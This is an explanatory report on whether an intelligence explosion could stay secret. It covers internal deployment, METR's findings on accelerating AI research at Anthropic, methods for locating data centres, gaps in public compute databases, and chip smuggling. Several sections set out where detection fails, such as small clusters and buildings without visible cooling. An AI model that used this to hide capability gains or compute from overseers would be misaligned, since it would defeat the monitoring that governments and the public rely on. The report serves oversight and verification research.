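# Could an Intelligence Explosion Be Kept Secret? The Visibility of AGI Training

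## What would a secret intelligence explosion be, and what would have to stay hidden?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*). A secret intelligence explosion would run most or all of its course before people outside the project knew it had begun.

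AI companies now do part of what Good described. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that the developer Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from 1% about half a year earlier. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, do not think an explosion has started. They judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) makes the sceptic's case.

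An intelligence explosion could happen in secret because developers use their best systems in-house first. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research "could occur without external visibility". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models, adds that an explosion inside a company could let its owners accumulate enough power, undetected, to harm democratic institutions.

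### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive work. An intelligence explosion could start before AGI exists, because a system that is very good at AI research and mediocre at much else might be enough to start one. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be among the first kinds of work that AI fully automates.

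Training produces a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts its data well and solves the problems its developers set. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research. Both training and inference use compute, the computing work or capacity that AI chips supply, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in number of chips. A cluster is a large set of AI chips that can work together on one job. A frontier training run trains a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time.

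Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. In an intelligence explosion, internally deployed models would supply the research labour, since each running copy is in effect another researcher. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now.

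### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own improvement by several routes, which differ greatly in how many outsiders they involve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, the developer uses these improvements to train a better model, and that model takes over the research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips and so to better AI. In the chip production loop, robots and AI build and run more chip factories, down to mining the raw materials.

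| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Odds that the loop by itself speeds up over time | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model; much less to refine an existing one | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, many months to print the chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
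| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The last column shows effective compute, the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old software and chips. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

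A loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Davidson and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. At that rate, the same chips can then run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling arrives sooner. At 0.8 doublings, the chips can run only about 1.7 times as many, so each round takes longer than the one before and the process fades. The plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes. Chan and colleagues cite a narrower set of central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if full automation arrived, returns stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

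The column of delays matters most for secrecy. Better chip designs need no additional factories, but chipmakers have to refit the existing ones and print a new stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues guess that printing as many AI chips as the world already has would take about twelve months. That work involves companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and chip production would also involve mining, construction and energy firms. Only the software loop needs neither new chips nor new factories, so a single company with enough chips and good enough algorithms could run it on machines it already has.

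In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a fast software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress has to wait for hardware. A secret project in that position would have a lead, perhaps a large one, but to go further it would need help from many people who didn't know about it.

### The argument that it could stay secret

calebp (2025), in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, put the question directly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. calebp, who posts under that name alone, leads EA Funds, a grant-making organisation. The post comes with a warning that it may not meet a reader's standard for rigour, and its main claim is conditional: if an intelligence explosion happens in the next few years, it may well happen in secret. calebp's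 overall verdict is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

The post lists five objections. Training a powerful model might require interactions with customers, in which case the developer would have to offer an up-to-date model to a great many of them. Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, which gives a government less reason to run a covert project. Employees might leak or blow the whistle, and the risk grows with the importance of the work and the number of people who know about it. The computers and their power use would be hard to hide. AI companies also need to keep raising capital, which is much easier if they build in public.

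calebp accepts all five as reasonable and thinks none of them "damning", partly because AI workers could replace many of the people who might talk and partly because sales of weaker models could help to pay for the hidden ones. Ozzie Gooen, who replied under the post, doubted the picture more broadly. He thought a sudden jump in capability unlikely, and he expected competition to shrink the value of any small lead in intelligence, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones.

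### Hidden things and their audiences

The five objections concern different secrets. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not how good the model inside is. A resentful engineer may know that exactly without knowing where the chips are. A project might want to hide four things: the computing site, the work done there, the capability of the resulting system, and the speed of progress.

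The site consists of the halls of chips and their power supply and cooling. Even when everybody knows the address, the work done there can stay hidden because, as calebp points out, a data centre that serves weak models to consumers looks very similar to one that runs powerful AI agents for the company itself. A model's capability is hidden as long as the model is only deployed internally, because outsiders can't try it and depend on what the company publishes or what its staff let slip.

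Speed is the least visible of the four, since measuring it takes at least two dated readings of capability, and outsiders usually get a reading only when a company releases a model. If a developer releases a model every six months and its research suddenly runs twice as fast, insiders see smooth progress. Outsiders see no change until the next release, which improves on the last model by about twice as much as they expected, and if the developer skips that release, they learn nothing. calebp made much the same point to Gooen, that usefulness could rise continuously inside AI companies and still look discontinuous to everyone else.

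Secrecy also depends on who is looking. Rival states have satellites and spies, and they can keep looking for years. Competitors can't match those resources, but they know the field well enough to draw conclusions from small hints, and they hire from the same pool of people. The public relies on released models, the press and whatever the companies choose to say.

The developer's own government has the strongest powers to demand information, but has made little use of them with AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares AI with nuclear power and drugs. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration. By contrast, outsiders learn about AI inside a developer only when the company decides to disclose it. Chan and colleagues similarly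 found in September 2026 that mandatory reporting rules either did not adequately cover AI research inside companies or did not specify what the companies should report.

calebp finds a motive for hiding from each of these audiences. A rival state might steal the system, the home government might shut the project down or nationalise it, competitors might race harder, and the public might panic. But a project that succeeds with one audience can fail with another, and two cases show how far apart the answers can be.

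The first is real, though partial. Anthropic is a famous company, and nobody doubted that it was training and using advanced models in 2026. On 5 November METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, published the results of an eleven-week investigation there. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The investigation covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released, whose training had finished in July, August–September and September–October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's findings (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement),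 explains that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models' results contradict this.

This was not a complete secret, because Anthropic gave METR access and had already published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 times in the documents that accompany its models. A doubled pace with human researchers still in control is also well short of an intelligence explosion. But the oldest of the three models had been finished for more than three months by the time METR's findings came out, and Anthropic did not have to hide any buildings. The case also makes a premise of calebp's post outdated, that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. By December 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should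 release their secret internal models*, was proposing a rule against this gap, under which no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

A company could hide an intelligence explosion from the public without hiding it from a foreign intelligence service. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 polemic from Situational Awareness, argued that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. That opinion is dated and proves nothing about security in 2026. But if it were even partly right, a rival state could know how fast a company was really progressing when its customers did not.

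In the second case, which is hypothetical, a government builds its own cluster and wants to keep a rival government from learning that it exists. Public opinion hardly matters here, and there is no release schedule to consider because nothing is released. The government has to hide the site from the rival's satellites and agents for much longer than the intelligence explosion itself would last, because calebp expects most data-centre construction to come before the explosion starts. The post illustrates the difficulty with a satellite image of one site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, in which a football field is a small green rectangle in one corner. If the rival finds such a site, the government has lost its secret, even if the rival never learns what the model inside can do. The government's chances of keeping the secret therefore depend heavily on how large a cluster the project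 needs and how reliably outsiders can find one of that size.

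## How large are frontier training clusters, and how are they found?

The largest AI sites can each draw about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of electricity, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, ranks these sites using public evidence. In early November 2026, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ranked first with an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power, the power its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had led in September, was second with 946 MW. Its owner is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI. The order may have changed again since, because an edition of Epoch AI's database with 99 sites, compared with 96 in late November, puts Colossus 2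 first at 1,246 MW.

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The figures below come from Epoch AI's November database, except those for the Chinese site, which come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column divides computing capacity by power.

| Site | Owner | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
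|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips deliver less compute per megawatt than the mostly Nvidia chips at the next three sites. Huawei's Ascend chips deliver less than half as much compute per megawatt as the chips in Abilene.

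One site can hold several clusters. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other (roughly within 10 km) and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2, for example, is used by three companies. The figures are therefore upper limits on what one training run could use. A site's average consumption is also typically 60–80% of its capacity. Rankings vary between analysts. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach a gigawatt.

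By Epoch AI's count, the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The compute record has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. In September 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's compute series was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with 100,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has eleven times as much compute, and Microsoft plans to finish a 2,263 MW site in Wisconsin in 2028. To match the leaders, a secret project would have to hide a bigger site every year. A project that needed only 100,000 H100e would be less conspicuous than it would have been in 2024, because at least twenty known sites had that much by mid-2026.

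### How long a training run takes

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced SpaceXAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six), so there have probably been larger runs since Grok 4, but too little public information for anyone to estimate their size. However, newer models do not always take more compute. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's model data, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6×10²⁵ operations, roughly a sixth of the figure for the older GPT-4.5.

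The length of a run follows from the number of operations and the speed of the chips:

Training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100 can perform at most 1.979×10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most frontier training runs use this format, as far as Epoch AI knows. In practice, chips reach only a share of that peak, called utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 100,000 H100e perform about 7.9×10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of Grok 4's size takes 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days. With 10,000 H100e, it takes two years. At 30% utilisation, the larger cluster would still need only 97 days.

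| Compute | Run of 5×10²⁶ operations | Run five times as large | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2 years | 10 years | About 14 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 73 days | 1 year | About 139 MW |
| 1,112,000 H100e (all of Colossus 2) | 6.6 days | 33 days | 946 MW |

A hundred thousand H100 chips draw roughly 130 to 140 MW. The closest real case in Epoch AI's records is Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100 equivalents and 139 MW of IT power in September 2024. The smaller power figures in the table are scaled down from that site. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion in capital per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, the 139 MW site would cost about $5.3 billion and the 14 MW site about $0.5 billion.

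The smallest cluster in the table, at 14 MW, would be much easier to overlook, because Epoch AI generally includes an American site only if its planned IT power is about 100 MW or more. But its owner would need two years to train a model of Grok 4's size, and if frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, the leaders' runs would by then be 25 times larger. Developers can, to some extent, use longer runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A developer that can't wait longer can build faster or spread a run over several clusters. An intelligence explosion would also need compute beyond the training run itself, for experiments and for the AI systems doing the research.

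### From a lead to an address

Epoch AI's analysts usually start from someone else's lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a commercial database or a social media post. OpenAI's Abilene site was already in Epoch's older list of chip clusters. The data company Aterio reported Goodnight, a site for Google. The team learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times.

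A lead can be as vague as the name of a county. In the Mississippi case, the analysts had read that some of the buildings were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there could have been data centres, and they matched an Amazon site that the analysts had already identified in Indiana. The analysts have also found sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

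To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, the analysts look for three things together:

- Cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery to remove it usually extends outside the building, on the roof or around the walls. From above it looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators. These are mostly diesel units, which stand in a line along the building and sometimes have visible exhaust stacks.
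- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a building often encloses it, but the cables coming out still show.

When the images fail, a text search often finds a permit with the exact address. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists at least the number and capacity of its generators. Many applications also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup power to cover a site's peak demand, so generator capacity can indicate the site's size, but the largest AI sites increasingly lack full backup.

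Permits are most useful for learning what a company intends to build, and photographs for learning what it has built so far. But plans change, and some local governments don't put their permits online. The rules differ even more outside the United States, so analysts often have to assess sites there without permit records.

### From cooling fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to estimate power first, because compute and cost follow from it, and that cooling is a very useful clue when nobody has published the power. The team fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It takes the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit, and gives the amount of heat that the unit can remove.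 The rest of Epoch AI's calculation is a chain of multiplications and divisions:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979×10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also removes. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computers. The default is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, set at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside those servers.

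A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a clean test of the first step. Aerial photographs show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, which makes about 212 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove, not how many chips are inside.

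The number of chips depends on their type, which can't be seen in photographs of a finished building. Unless the company has named the chips, the analysts infer the type from estimates of who owned which chips at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on a better source, SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. The filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch's analysts took to mean the power of the AI servers. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. In September 2025, before the cluster started up, the analysts had counted 121 chillers on the site, enough for about 200 MW.

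The widely quoted estimate of 946 MW comes from the same document. The filing's three stages add up to about 830 MW of server power, which is multiplied by the factor of 1.14 to get the total. The cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 MW, and the power equipment alone about 900 MW. An outsider without the filing would therefore have come within about 10% of the published estimate, but that estimate isn't based on satellite images alone.

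Sources disagree about Abilene, where Epoch AI's six estimates of total facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some come from direct reports and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Its analysts compared them and judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Dividing that by the default PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, the figure Epoch AI records for the whole site in September 2025, presumably when one building was running.

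### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, estimated at 946 MW, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW. New Carlisle's range overlaps with almost all of this, so nobody can be confident which site is larger. This uncertainty hardly matters for secrecy, because a hidden site is exposed once a rival finds it, even if the rival doesn't know its exact size.

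The cooling model could in principle be less accurate, since product specifications allow the real capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Its predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values that the team could find. But the team had tuned the model on those values after some larger errors, so it is probably somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar designs than these results suggest.

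At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts counted the cooling units correctly but mistook them for evaporative cooling towers. Their model gave 1.5 gigawatts for one building, about two-thirds of what they now expect from the entire campus in 2028. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The method also doesn't work on some buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's chips.

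Estimates for Huawei's Horinger site suggest that errors can be larger where there is less paperwork. In the data behind its September 2026 study of power records, Epoch AI put the site at 150 MW by February of that year, citing a Chinese news page. In November, after examining the images building by building, Epoch AI put it at 42 MW until May. The estimate had been more than three times too high, well outside the usual margin, even though the site's location was already known. The error was mostly in the timing, since the site did reach 170 MW in August, but that difference would matter to anyone trying to judge how far a rival has got.

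### What satellite images add

These estimates mix so many kinds of evidence that it is hard to say how much the satellites contribute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* comes closer to isolating their contribution by comparing photographs of two sites with what companies and public bodies had said about them. Its author was a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

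In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and said construction had begun. An image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, it had first promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

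The other site was Colossus 1, where the author identified the substations, turbines and cooling equipment and compared them with public records. A map published by the local utility gave one substation a capacity of 150 MW. Later images show a third substation of about the same size, from which the author inferred another 150 MW. This agreed with an expansion the utility had announced before the main photograph was taken, so it tested the method rather than uncovering new capacity. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

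xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight had revealed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The author thinks purchased satellite images could have revealed the surplus just as well.

In all these cases, the observers already knew where to look. The study concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may look too generic to pick out. Clouds can also block the view, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each. That price would matter less to a government with its own satellites than to a research institute.

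Satellite images show only the outside of a data centre. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of the chips inside are all difficult to determine from these images. The Federation of American Scientists study acknowledges that the images don't show chips, but defends using them for broad estimates of capacity and recommends trying thermal images as well. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be fine enough to show warm buildings and cooling equipment.

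### How early construction becomes visible

Data centres are easiest to spot during construction. Builders first clear a large area to bare earth, which is visible even in low-resolution satellite images. Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, provides such images free, at about ten metres per pixel. Epoch AI says that low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting. It dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or from a local permit. Sharper images are available less regularly, so analysts save them for details such as the number of fans.

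After clearing the site, builders lay the foundations, put up the steel frame, roof and outer walls, and then install the cooling equipment and substations. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that an analyst who sees images of the foundations before the roof covers them might estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Epoch AI assumes that the first chips will run 150 days after the roof is on, and postpones that date if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

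Construction gives outsiders a good deal of warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus 2 was faster. Its builders began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first cluster was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site had reached 946 MW. A rival checking the area once a year could have missed the entire first stage, but monthly checks would have given several chances to see it.

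Analysts can't tell from cleared land what a building will be for. At Horinger, clearing began in October 2023 in three zones at once, after an official ceremony. Two of the zones later got the kind of cooling that suggests AI work, and the third did not. Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating in June 2025, twenty months after the clearing began, partly because coloured blurs on the cooling fans suggested they were turning. In 2023 an analyst could have said that Huawei was building something very large there, but would have needed to see the cooling equipment to tell which parts were for AI.

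To hide a cluster from a rival, a government would have to get through all these stages without attracting attention. No case so far tests that directly, because the builders were commercial companies that applied for permits, issued press releases or held ceremonies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered the harder case of a well-resourced state that secretly breaks a treaty. They warned that covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and preferred to track the chips, since few companies can make them and one training run might be split across many sites. Epoch AI's database is incomplete even without such an adversary. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

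## How much computing power is missing from public records?

Epoch AI's central estimate suggests that more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites missing from its database. The institute put its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the missing share could range from 21% to 70%.

Epoch AI gets the percentage by dividing the compute at all its listed sites by the compute of all the AI chips that the main manufacturers have sold. Most of these companies don't publish their sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by the chip's likely price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes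 the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, leaving out China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

The evidence for other manufacturers is thinner. For Google's chips, the analysts start from what its supplier Broadcom says about revenue and work out a price from production costs. For Huawei's, they combine outside analysts' estimates. A secret Chinese project might well use Huawei chips, which are among the hardest for outsiders to count reliably.

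In November 2025 the database had only 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that customers had received worldwide, or about 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The technology news site TechSpot misreported Epoch AI's 15% figure. Its article gives 15% as the share of compute in a "hidden subset" of facilities that no news story, rumour or existing database mentions. In Epoch AI's announcement, 15% is the share at the 13 listed sites, so about 85% was unlisted at the time. Unlisted sites were not necessarily secret. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, was publicly known and already running, but it was not listed because the first version of the database covered only American sites.

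### Why most unlisted sites are probably not secret

Epoch AI mostly works through data centres in order of computing capacity, and with some exceptions it includes only those that started operating in 2024 or later. An older data centre can therefore be missing even if its owner advertises it. The biggest gap is probably among sites under 100 MW. They attract less news coverage, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI also struggles with places that don't publish permits and with buildings that have no visible fans, such as Amazon's, though it expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

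Ownership figures also suggest that much of the missing compute belongs to well-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that share still held in December 2026, and the database had missed every chip owned by anyone else. Those chips would account for only 29 of the 54 missing percentage points, so the other 25 would have to be at unlisted sites owned by the five companies. One of them could still be hiding a project, but the gap can be explained without one, because a small research institute may not have catalogued all of their data centres yet.

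This helps explain the missing share, but it doesn't rule out a hidden cluster. According to Epoch AI, the 99 sites in the database at the end of November had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If unlisted sites get about as much compute from each megawatt, 46% coverage leaves about 18 gigawatts unlisted. Even 79% coverage, the top of the range, would leave about 4 gigawatts, thirty times the power of Colossus 1 when it had 100,000 H100e. Coverage would have to be almost complete to rule out a hidden cluster the size of Colossus 1 at that point.

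Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tried to narrow the gap by looking at who owns the chips. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and their paper asks whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. Using Epoch AI's data, they start from 20.2 million AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.1 million are attributed only to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

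The limit is loose, since a million H100-class chips would nearly match all of Stargate Abilene. It also depends on a guess about how many of the remaining chips researchers could trace. Even when the buyer is known, the chips may have moved since. Epoch AI says its ownership estimates don't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, so some of those chips may still be counted under a company that no longer has them.

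Governments can also gather information that isn't available to public databases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists inspections of suspect sites, infrared images and confidential records from firms that supply data centres with specialised parts other than chips. It adds that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect with these methods. Most of them also require a treaty or a cooperative supplier, although spy agencies can sometimes get the same information covertly.

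Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a search could find sites as small as about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW by their reckoning, provided that nobody is deliberately hiding them. At that size the cooling equipment is unusual for the size of the building, whereas a site with a tenth of that capacity needs only the sort of equipment that hospitals and hotels have. The paper's main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. That is encouraging for the larger sites, but testing the classifier on known data centres doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise across an entire country.

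Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident about detecting sites that are deliberately hidden. They say that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also note that their threshold comes from a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### How many chips have gone astray

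Export controls have produced the best evidence on missing chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how many had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It makes two separate estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips obtained in China.

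For the first estimate, the researchers collected twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court, although the total is often called the documented amount.

The larger case, about 141,000 H100e, concerns the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked the company's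 sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and the model allows for anything from none to all of them.

The researchers then corrected for false or exaggerated reports and, more importantly, for smuggling that nobody had noticed. They assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about 25% of the trade, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note in the study puts the top at 60%). The real amount would be four times the detected amount at 25% detection, but only 1.25 times at 80%. No direct measurement of the detection rate exists, so the researchers drew partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median for this method is 530,000 H100e. This is less than four times the 282,000, which would be more than 1.1 million, because they first discounted the reports and allowed for chips that never reached China.

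The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Press reports from 2024 described between 70 and 100 sellers. The researchers use a range of 38 to 150 for that year and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. They assume a typical seller sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit is higher for April to July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The researchers then scale up the result because they think about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers.

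| Estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk's earlier estimate | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

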